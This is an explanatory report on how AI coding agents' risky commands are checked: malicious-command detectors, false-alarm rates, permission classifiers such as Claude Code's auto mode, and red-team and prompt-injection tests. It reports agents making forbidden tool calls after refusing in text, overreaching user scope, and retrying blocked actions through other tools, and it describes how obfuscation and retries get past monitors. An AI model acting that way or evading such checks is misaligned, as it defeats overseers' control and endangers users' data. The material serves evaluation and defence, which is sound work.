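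For encoded commands, the most worrying figure is the 34.3% refusal rate for malware analysis. A user who asks what a suspicious line of base64 does is asking for malware analysis. If training has made the assistant wary of anything that resembles an attack, it may refuse to explain the command to someone trying to avoid running it.

### Refusing in words but not in actions

An assistant that declines a request in conversation may still carry it out when it has tools. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave six models simulated tools in six fields, including medicine, finance and software operations. Each field had seven scenarios designed to get the model to do something forbidden, such as retrieving patients' records, and two that requested something permitted.

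The researchers varied the instructions the model received before the user's request. They used a neutral version, one requiring the model to verify that every action was authorised, and one encouraging it to use tools freely. They applied fixed rules to determine whether a tool call was forbidden, and used a text search to check the model's final message for a refusal. The study produced 17,420 usable results. The table covers the forbidden scenarios.

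| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, safety instructions | Refused in text but made the call, neutral | Refused in text but made the call, safety instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 4% |

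The last two columns are low partly because most models seldom refused. Even when a model refused in text, it sometimes made the forbidden call anyway. With instructions that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those cases (79.3%), while Claude did so in 7.2% of its refusals. With the safety instructions, the rate ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

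Much of Claude's lead comes from how often it used no tools. With neutral instructions, it made no tool call in 74% of cases. When models used at least one tool, they all avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

The results are also harder to interpret because the tool calls came before the final message. A model may have retrieved the data, recognised what it was and then declined to pass it on. Recognition at that stage would be a partial success with patients' records, but it would be no use with a download-and-execute command, because the program would already have run.

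Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training, which mostly rewards good text, only partly affects how a model chooses tools. They present this as a hypothesis, since they observed the models' behaviour and didn't examine their internals. One of their examples suggests a different problem, that a model can recognise a danger and act anyway. In its reasoning, Claude identified a request as an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, on the grounds that the tools' own access controls would stop it if necessary.

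The study didn't test shell commands, and its tools returned sensitive data to anyone who asked, which a real system might not. But its results are a good reason not to rely on refusal rates measured in conversation. An assistant trained mainly on conversation needs a separate test of the commands it tries to run.

### Training on actions

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the second aim. Its method, MOSAIC, trains an agent to plan its next step, check that step for danger if necessary, and then either call a tool or refuse. The agent refuses by calling a tool that ends the task, so it can't refuse in words and then carry on.

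MOSAIC has the agent attempt each training task four times, and an LLM judge compares the attempts in pairs. This avoids the enormous effort of labelling every step of every session. An attempt earns one point for each comparison it wins and half a point for each tie. The judge sees the intermediate tool calls, so it can notice a dangerous step even when the final answer looks harmless.

The researchers trained four open models and tested them on tasks unlike those in training. The last column covers attacks hidden in a tool's output. This case is the closest to an assistant picking up a malicious command during honest work, because the user has asked for nothing harmful.

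| Model | Harmful tasks refused, before and after | Harmless tasks refused, before and after | Hidden attacks that succeeded, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 40% → 33% |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 43% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 28% → 39% |
| Qwen3-30B | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 30% → 18% |

No model improved in all three columns. Phi-4 had been refusing far too often, and training made it more useful but easier to attack. The other three resisted hidden attacks better but refused more harmless tasks. Small differences mean little, because refusal rates for harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94% across six further training runs of Qwen2.5-7B.

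The explicit check seemed to help. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B without it, the model refused only 59% of harmful tasks. The model writes the check in the same reply as the action, and Khullar and colleagues found this arrangement prone to self-attribution bias. Training may reduce that bias, but Agarwal and colleagues didn't measure it. They warn that a model may write a sound safety check and then act against it.

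*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training that rewards an agent for running harmless tools, refusing malicious ones and asking the user about sensitive ones. At first, the researchers penalised the markup that introduces a tool call to discourage malicious calls. The model could still try to call the tool without the markup, so they trained a separate classifier to recognise a real refusal.

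It is also unclear how well such training would transfer to a shell. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) points out that such research mostly uses structured tools, whose names and arguments show what an action does. An agent can learn to be careful with a tool called "delete account". But every shell command goes through the same tool, so the agent has to recognise danger from the command string alone, which may be encoded.

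Balancing safety and usefulness remains difficult even when tools are clearly described. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 sets of related tasks and found none that consistently did well at both completing authorised work and blocking hidden harm.

### Training a reviewer

OpenAI has trained a model for the third aim, reviewing another model's output, although it looks for bugs rather than dangerous commands. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer that comments on proposed changes to a program. Most earlier attempts gave the reviewing model only the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. OpenAI's reviewer can read the whole repository (all of the project's files) and run code to check suspected bugs.

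Given only the changed lines, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Dedicated training improved it further. People judged a smaller share of the trained reviewer's comments on open-source projects to be wrong or unimportant. The post shows this improvement in a chart but doesn't state its size.

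The researchers deliberately accepted that the reviewer would miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They want each comment to have a high expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Inside OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is fairly good evidence that the comments were useful, though an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one.

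The same formula could give a different balance for malicious commands, since missing one may do far more harm than missing an ordinary bug. The reviewer also examines changes when they are about to become part of a project, and by then an agent may have run hundreds of commands.

Other researchers have built reviewers for individual actions. *ToolSafe* (2026) presents a guard model that judges each tool call before the agent makes it.

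### Training on malicious commands

Some researchers have trained language models directly on malicious commands. Like the earlier neural detectors, these models do well on familiar commands, but their results on disguised ones are less certain.

In *SENTINEL*, Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind today's assistants, to tell malicious Windows commands from harmless ones. Their dataset had 7,049 commands, of which 436 were malicious. BERT correctly classified 99.29% of the commands set aside for validation, but a detector that called every command harmless would have been right about 94% of the time. On a balanced set of 100 commands based on a real state-sponsored hacking campaign, BERT caught only 58% of the malicious ones.

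The researchers also disguised 250 commands using eight methods, including base64. BERT's accuracy on these was 72.0%. Adding disguised commands to its training data raised this to 86.0%, and the researchers' full system, which also reads commands character by character, reached 91.2%. The paper doesn't say whether the added training examples used the same eight methods as the test. If they did, the 86.0% shows only how well BERT handles the kinds of disguise it was trained on.

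Security training can introduce weaknesses. In *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics*, Fetterman (2026) compared Llama 3.1 with Foundation-Sec, a version further trained on cybersecurity material. The models classified 74 matched pairs of ordinary PowerShell scripts, with one malicious and one harmless script in each pair. Foundation-Sec classified every script correctly, and Llama classified 95.3% correctly. Fetterman then rewrote malicious scripts that the models had recognised, without changing what the scripts did. Foundation-Sec missed 19 of the 153 rewritten scripts, while Llama missed none.

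The misses came from a few kinds of rewriting, and Foundation-Sec still caught the scripts that Fetterman had rewritten with base64. When it missed a script, its activations still contained evidence that the script was malicious, but later computation reversed the effect of that evidence. Fetterman attributes this to the extra training, which he says tied the model's judgment too closely to the usual form of certain commands. Telling the model to consider the script's overall purpose fixed one group of misses but created others.

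Llama may have got a perfect score simply because it was more inclined to call scripts malicious. It was the model more likely to flag harmless scripts, and Fetterman didn't rewrite any harmless ones.

*Lightweight Yet Secure* (2026) trained small models to find and repair insecure PowerShell, with accuracy comparable to GPT-4o's, but it addresses administrators' mistakes rather than malware. The language models that Liu and colleagues compared with CARE had no special training on malicious shell commands, so their results also don't show whether such training works.

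Apparently no one has published a test of an assistant trained to recognise encoded download-and-execute commands in its own output. AI companies may have run such tests privately. A convincing test would keep some encodings out of the training data, as Akhi did, and include harmless commands in the same encodings.

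## How many false alarms can such a check afford?

Nearly all the commands a coding agent writes are harmless, so even a check that seldom makes mistakes can raise more false alarms than real ones. The check's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, follows from the base rate, the detection rate and the false-positive rate:

precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

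The numerator is the share of all commands that are dangerous and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all commands that are harmless but flagged.

In its main test, CARE had a detection rate of 75.91% and a false-positive rate of 0.91%. Liu and colleagues apply these rates to 10,000 commands, 1% of them dangerous, and the first row below shows the result. The other rows use the same rates with fewer dangerous commands.

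| Dangerous commands in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless commands blocked | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 91 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 91 | 0.8% |

Half of the alarms are real when the false-positive rate is roughly the detection rate times the base rate. For CARE, that means a false-positive rate of about 0.8% if one command in 100 is dangerous, and 0.08% if one in 1,000 is.

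Nobody knows which row fits coding agents. Liu and colleagues say that public collections can't settle this, and the answer probably differs between an agent that edits its owner's code and one that reads strangers' web pages. CARE's false-positive rate is also uncertain because it is based on only three false alarms among 329 safe commands. The true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.6%, which in the first row would put the share of real alarms between 71% and 22%. At the 8% false-positive rate measured on one of the other collections, CARE would block about 790 harmless commands, and fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

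### Why test scores hide the problem

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument, from a 2000 paper, that a computer intrusion detector is useful only if its false-alarm rate is very low. None of the data-mining detectors of that period got below one false alarm in 1,000, and according to the 2022 review, researchers still have no clear idea of what counts as low.

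Test sets make the problem easy to miss because they contain a far higher share of attacks than real use does. In CARE's main test, 40% of the 549 commands were dangerous, and 167 of the 170 alarms were correct, a precision of 98%. Such a mix is useful because if only 1% of the commands had been dangerous, the researchers would have had only five or six attacks for measuring detection. A balanced test can measure the detection rate and the false-positive rate well, but precision, accuracy and F1 change with the share of attacks. Liu and colleagues warn that their F1 scores on balanced sets don't predict F1 in use.

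*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for the misuse of 16 legitimate Windows programs. Malicious examples were scarce, so Stamp balanced the data with artificial ones interpolated between the real ones. In testing, the detector averaged 99.8% precision and caught 99.0% of the malicious examples. On a live stream of commands from many computers, it produced far more false alarms than expected.

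Stamp attributes the false alarms to the base rate. That explains why most of the alarms were false, but harmless commands in the live stream that were unlike any in the training data may also have raised the false-positive rate itself. Stamp doesn't give the counts needed to separate the two causes. It recommends that a detector of malicious commands not send alerts straight to analysts, or at least filter them first, for example with a list of known harmless commands.

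### Moving the threshold

A developer who thinks CARE misses too many dangerous commands can lower its threshold, the score at which it stops allowing a command. Liu and colleagues tried six thresholds on the main test, using the version that has no LLM judge and blocks every command scoring at or above the threshold. The last column assumes that 1% of commands are dangerous.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
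|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% | 4% |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 4% |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% | 27% |
| 0.25 | 48.18% | 1.82% | 21% |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% | 19% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.15 to 0.10 catches another 46 dangerous commands in the test and blocks another 70 safe ones, and the F1 score falls only from 85.0 to 83.7. But if 1% of commands were dangerous, the same change would add about 100 false alarms for each extra dangerous command caught, and F1 would fall from 43 to 8.

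CARE's scoring may explain the sudden jump. Any program not on its list of about 250 names gets a default score of 0.35 for meaning, which adds 0.105 to the total. A plain network fetch adds 0.12. Both totals fall between 0.10 and 0.15, so at the lower threshold CARE blocks every program it doesn't know and every use of a download tool. The researchers also tried doubling the weight on meaning without changing the threshold, which pushes the same commands over the threshold, and the detection and false-positive rates were identical to those at 0.10. If this explanation is right, adding names to the list would help more than adjusting the threshold, because no threshold can separate two commands with the same score.

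Raising the threshold doesn't help either. When it rises from 0.15 to 0.25, CARE loses more than a third of its detections and still raises just as many false alarms. The harmless commands it still blocks have high scores, presumably because they match a rule or touch a sensitive file.

### What repeated denials cost

A false alarm also affects what the agent does next. Liu and colleagues gave an agent 300 harmless tasks, such as counting the different browsers that had visited a website in the past hour. They tested it once with a single attempt and once with up to five turns, so that it could try again after a denial.

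| Check | Denials, single attempt | Denials, up to five turns | Tasks completed, up to five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 196 |
| CARE | 1 | 4 | 196 |
| CARE without the judge | 7 | 16 | 193 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 10 | 45 | 187 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 | 87 | 172 |
| LLM judge on every command | 44 | 176 | 173 |
| Self-judge | 49 | 217 | 170 |
| Granite Guardian | 131 | 529 | 148 |

For most of the checks, denials roughly quadrupled when the agent had more turns. Extra commands can't explain that, because without any check the agent needed only 1.7 turns on average. More likely, an agent whose command was denied tried a similar one and was denied again.

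The number of denials only roughly predicts how many tasks the agent loses. GPT-OSS-Safeguard issued half as many denials as the LLM judge, but the agent lost about the same number of tasks, 24 against 23. Extra turns didn't reliably help the agent recover. It had lost 22 tasks under the LLM judge when it had only one attempt. The agent lost no tasks to CARE's four denials, which is a good result, but these were short tasks.

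Even a low false-alarm rate can make a false alarm likely over a long session. If each harmless command had an independent 0.91% chance of a false alarm, a session with 100 commands would have a 60% chance of at least one. For comparison, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial from Claude Code's own check. Some of those denials were presumably correct.

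### Comparing detectors at a fixed false-positive rate

To account for the base rate, malware researchers often set a limit on false alarms first and then compare detection rates at that limit. Hendler and colleagues did this for PowerShell, using limits of one false alarm in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

Trizna, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Synthetic Data-Driven Detection of Living-Off-the-Land Reverse Shells*, set a much stricter limit of one false alarm per 100,000 events. A reverse shell is a command that makes a compromised computer connect to an attacker's machine and take orders from it. The harmless commands in their data came from a company network of about 50,000 Linux machines, which records some 12 million events a day. At that rate, the network would have 120 false alarms a day. One in 10,000 would mean 1,200, which the researchers consider impractical. CARE's 0.91%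 would mean about 109,000, although ignoring repeated commands would reduce all three counts.

Real reverse shells are rare, so the researchers generated malicious commands from templates of known attacks, filling in details that resembled normal activity on the network. They set aside 30% of the templates for the test.

| Detector | F1 score | Detection rate at one false alarm in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
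| Signature rules | 6.5 | 3.4% |
| Decision trees, trained without generated variants | 0.8 | 7.1% |
| Decision trees, trained with them | 99.98 | 99.9% |
| Random forest, trained with them | 98.5 | 84.1% |
| Convolutional network, trained with them | 97.3 | 99.6% |
| One transformer design, trained with them | 97.5 | 0% |

The last two rows best show why this method is useful. The transformer, a relative of the networks behind today's language models, has a slightly higher F1 score than the convolutional network. But at the false-alarm limit the company could accept, the transformer catches nothing, while the convolutional network catches almost everything.

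The method needs a lot of data. Even with about 235,000 harmless commands in the test, a limit of one false alarm in 100,000 allows only two, so three harmless commands with extremely high scores would reduce a detector's result to zero. The 99.9% figure also depends on attackers writing commands much like the templates. When Trizna and colleagues disguised the test commands, the decision trees' accuracy on them fell to zero and recovered only after the trees were trained on altered examples.

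BERT also looks less effective under a fixed limit on false alarms. In tests by Shoeb and colleagues, it had 99.29% accuracy on Windows commands, but at one false alarm in 1,000 it caught 69.7% of the malicious ones. The researchers' full system caught 81.8% at the same limit. A separate part of that system, which looks for unusual commands, flags about 5% of harmless ones at its standard setting, which the researchers estimate would mean thousands of alerts a day in a large company.

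Checks for coding agents haven't had a comparable test. CARE's 329 safe commands are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, and even the highest threshold in the table above still produced five false alarms. A useful test would need tens of thousands of harmless commands from real agents.

### When ordinary work looks like an attack

Agents complicate this further because their normal behaviour resembles an intruder's. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* examines a week of alerts from June 2026 on Windows machines where the security firm's customers used coding agents. Many came from rules meant to detect password theft. In one example that Sophos considers almost certainly harmless, an agent decrypted saved browser data to automate a browsing session. Sophos also had to adjust a rule it wrote more than five years ago to catch lightly obfuscated PowerShell, because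 the rule matched commands from agents, which format text in a similar way.

The post gives percentages of affected machines but not the number of commands, so we can't calculate a false-positive rate from it. It does show that a rate measured on commands written by people may underestimate the rate for commands written by agents.

In July 2026, the security company Elastic investigated a Mac on which a developer used Claude Code. The machine had been producing alerts for three days, including malware warnings about VPN and tunnelling software. There was also a surge of alerts from a rule that fires whenever an AI tool starts another program, even for routine work such as checking the status of a code project.

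On July 23, a Claude Code session running in a mode that skips permission prompts did several things that would worry an analyst. It sent a username and password to a temporary web address and downloaded spending figures. It then opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running after a restart. Several rules fired, but none covered the whole sequence.

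An intruder might have done all this to keep access to the machine, but a developer might equally have asked Claude to put a private dashboard online and keep it there. The tunnel services are popular with both groups, so their poor reputation scores didn't help much to tell the two apart. A Russian status message in the script didn't help much either, since it simply meant "check". Elastic published the case without choosing between the two explanations.

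It recommends keeping alerts about passwords, tunnels and persistent background jobs prominent even when a trusted agent is responsible, and treating the rule about AI tools starting programs as background information. This is sensible because a rule that fires on nearly everything an agent does has almost no precision as an alarm, though it can still help an analyst work out which program started what.

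### Block, ask, retry or log

A check with low precision can still be useful. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, CARE raises about 12 false alarms for each dangerous command it catches, so blocking is worthwhile when running a dangerous command does more harm than 12 mistaken blocks. A command that infects a computer easily meets that condition if each mistaken block delays the user by a few seconds, but less obviously if each one halts an overnight job.

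The same reasoning could even justify CARE's lower threshold, which adds 100 false alarms for each extra catch. But it leaves out that people can remove the check, which would then catch nothing. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* states, "An agent rollout that slows developers down gets uninstalled."

Asking the user makes a false alarm less disruptive, since the user can approve a harmless command and carry on. But the user can also approve a dangerous one. In a study by Anthropic, people rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, if CARE asked about the 76 dangerous commands it catches in 10,000 commands, users would stop about 13 of them early in a session and about four after 50 or more prompts. People might pay more attention if they saw only flagged commands, but they would still learn that most warnings are false,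 unless dangerous commands were common.

The check can also return the denial to the agent so that it can try another approach. Claude Code does this in auto mode, where a classifier decides on most risky actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that a false positive then leads to a single retry, and that the software escalates to a human after three denials in a row or 20 in a session. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a check with many false positives may lead to more than one retry, since Granite Guardian's denials kept accumulating.

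When an alarm is correct, retrying gives the dangerous command more chances to get past the check. Suppose a planted instruction has redirected the agent, and each new version of the command has an independent 24% chance of getting through, which was CARE's miss rate in the main test. Over three attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 56%. Real attempts aren't independent, so this figure is only illustrative. Agents also retry blocked actions when no attacker is involved. Sophos recorded OpenAI's Codex trying to download the official Python installer with a built-in Windows tool that attackers often misuse. After several blocks over ten minutes, Codex switched to another such tool, which Sophos also blocked. Codex needed an approved way to install Python, but apparently wasn't told of one when it was blocked.

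Logging is the least disruptive response. Elastic attached a script to the coding tool Cursor that approves every action immediately and then records it. In two months it collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. If the script crashes, the action still goes ahead. Analysts can search the records for downloads that go straight to a shell, and a false match takes them a little time but interrupts no one. But by the time they find a real download-and-execute command, the program has already run.

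A company could still use a log to prepare for blocking. It could run a check silently over its own agents' recorded commands, count the harmless ones the check would have stopped, and fix the common causes before letting it block anything. Elastic's own system contains one likely cause of these false alarms. Elastic distributes its logging script to Linux machines that it doesn't manage centrally as base64 inside a command that decodes the script, compares it with a known fingerprint, installs it and runs it.

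## How well do the checks in deployed coding assistants work?

Two widely used coding agents now have a check that allows or blocks risky actions. Anthropic's Claude Code has auto mode, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review. Both companies introduced their checks in spring 2026 as an alternative to asking the user to approve each risky action.

### Why the companies replaced the user

When a coding assistant asks for permission, users almost always approve. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read plans more closely,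 although they also have more reasons to reject a plan.

The more permission prompts people see, the less attention they pay to each one, a problem usually called approval fatigue. Many also avoid the prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered anything run by Python or a similar program, which comes close to allowing every command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Similarly, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had allowed every command that begins with "python".

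An automatic check is therefore an improvement if it does better than a distracted user or no check at all, even if it doesn't match a careful reviewer.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode is now the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan. When Claude wants to do something, the software works through a fixed order, which Anthropic's documentation sets out:

1. The user's own rules come first. A rule that allows or forbids an action usually settles the matter. While auto mode is on, the software ignores rules broad enough to allow any code to run.
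2. Read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder go ahead, apart from changes to a few protected files.
3. Nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, which is a second language model.

A narrow rule can still let a harmful command skip the classifier. For example, if a user has allowed one particular command, the agent may add an option the user didn't anticipate. Anthropic offers a setting that sends almost every shell command to the classifier, but this adds a short delay each time.

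The classifier receives the user's messages, most of Claude's tool calls and the project's written instructions. It doesn't receive Claude's explanations, because a persuasive one could lead it to a bad decision. Claude might write, for instance, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The classifier also doesn't receive tool results, such as the contents of a web page, because an attacker could plant instructions in them. A planted instruction may still redirect Claude, but the classifier compares Claude's next command with what the user asked for.

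Anthropic tried other combinations of inputs. Adding Claude's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Showing it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. A drawback of withholding tool results is that, if Claude cancels a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked that number up or invented it.

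A separate probe scans tool results before Claude reads them and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. An attack through a web page therefore has to get past the probe and persuade Claude to issue a command that the classifier accepts.

The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs a single token, yes or no, for whether to block the action, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If the output is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the second stage reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed. The second stage can only release actions that the first has stopped, which is also how CARE uses its LLM judge.

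### The rule on downloading and executing code

The documentation's list of actions that the classifier blocks by default begins with downloading and executing code. This is a soft block, which a user can lift by describing the exact action. A general request isn't enough. To let Claude overwrite a repository's shared history, for example, a user has to ask for that specific step, not just for a cleanup. By the same logic, Claude should be able to run Rust's official installation script when a user asks for it, but not a similar command that it finds on a web page. Auto mode also has a hard block on data theft, which nothing the user writes in the conversation can lift.

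Auto mode allows Claude to install packages that a project already lists. npm runs these packages' installation scripts automatically, so a harmful script in a listed package could run even though the command looked like ordinary maintenance.

The classifier is instructed to judge what an action does rather than how it looks. If Claude writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier is supposed to judge the program. Anthropic doesn't describe a separate step that decodes base64, so the classifier apparently has to decode it itself. Kim and colleagues found that decoding gets harder with each extra layer of encoding.

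### Anthropic's first results

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data.

| Classifier | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
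| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage dismissed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms. It also dismissed about 11% of the correct alarms about overreach and 4% of those about theft. That is a good trade-off for a tool that runs all day, but these wrongly dismissed alarms made up more than half of the final misses in both sets.

The 17% represents only about nine of the 52 actions, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The set includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

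In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, one user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated the request as permission to overwrite the shared history. A better decoder or a longer list of dangerous commands wouldn't fix this kind of error.

The data-theft set is the closest to a test of encoded commands, because many of its attempts were obfuscated. But Anthropic doesn't give a separate rate for those attempts, and detecting a command that sends data out is different from detecting one that brings in a program. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it was tested, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

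### The August tests

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic compared it with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study, but not what it measured. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

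The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers rejected six that auto mode allowed. Another 110 got past both.

This experiment is strong evidence that people in such a setting miss most dangerous commands. Developers may miss fewer at work because, unlike the testers, they have their own code and passwords to lose. The experiment also didn't measure false alarms, so a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't list the dangerous commands, so we can't tell whether any of them were encoded or would have downloaded a program.

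Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session involved and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may arise because people who prefer manual approval do riskier work.

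Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode against deliberate attacks. Its *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists three methods: inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, running existing collections of attacks, and using a model to play a hostile agent. Apollo shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the classifier, including on attacks it had withheld.

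According to Anthropic, the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%. These figures combine attacks Anthropic had seen with attacks it hadn't, so they may slightly overstate the improvement. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version had also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to be real. The attacks covered data theft, sabotage of safety work and a broad range of other failures, but there is no separate result for download-and-execute commands.

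Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios in which an agent encountered planted instructions, and tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

Auto mode's classifier contributed little to that result because the models themselves resisted almost every attack. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The attacks aimed at data theft, financial fraud and phishing, and many took place in a web browser, so they don't show how auto mode handles a malicious shell command.

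### When the request is ambiguous

Independent researchers have reported much higher miss rates. Ji, Li and colleagues' *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) tested Claude Code in April on 128 administrative tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old files. Each request made the goal clear but left something else vague, such as which items it covered. The researchers used an answer key to assess 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope.

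This is partly because 36.8% of all actions were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often got the same result by editing a file. Among the 160 actions it did judge, the classifier missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The unchecked file edits matter less for download-and-execute commands, which normally go through the shell.

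Ji and colleagues don't think their figures contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the two tests used very different cases. Anthropic's 52 cases were actions that somebody had recognised as overreach, while the April study used requests whose limits might be unclear even to a careful reader.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on the same 128 tasks. In the original runs, their permission checks missed 54%, 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, respectively. The checks blocked permitted actions about as often as forbidden ones.

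But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results. In one task, the user asked the assistant to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't mention this limit, so no check could have identified it from the conversation.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating the limits, and had the checks judge the same actions again.

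| Agent | Out-of-scope actions missed, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Claude Code's figures are based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, and three runs on the original requests produced 13, 10 and 16 misses, but the improvement is far larger than that variation. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions may not be. When the agents themselves received the clearer requests, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs.

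Using a stronger model didn't remove the need for clear limits. When the researchers sent Claude Code's review requests to Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of the 24 to 1. But the model refused to review any of the 197 actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

The study also measured how much hiding tool results weakens a check. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier search result. Using a checking procedure based on Qwen Code's, the researchers found that models given clear limits missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without the tool results and 4% with them. None of those results contained planted instructions, so the experiment measured the drawback of Anthropic's precaution but not its benefit.

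Neither study tested download-and-execute commands. For a download, the equivalent of a missing limit would be missing information about which sources the machine's owner trusts. Auto mode lets a company list its trusted domains and package registry in the classifier's settings.

### When the command looks harmless

Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, welcomes the August results but wants "more independent confirmation". He accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. He worries most about a third-party package with instructions for the agent to run a second package that steals data. He doubts any version of auto mode could stop this, and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

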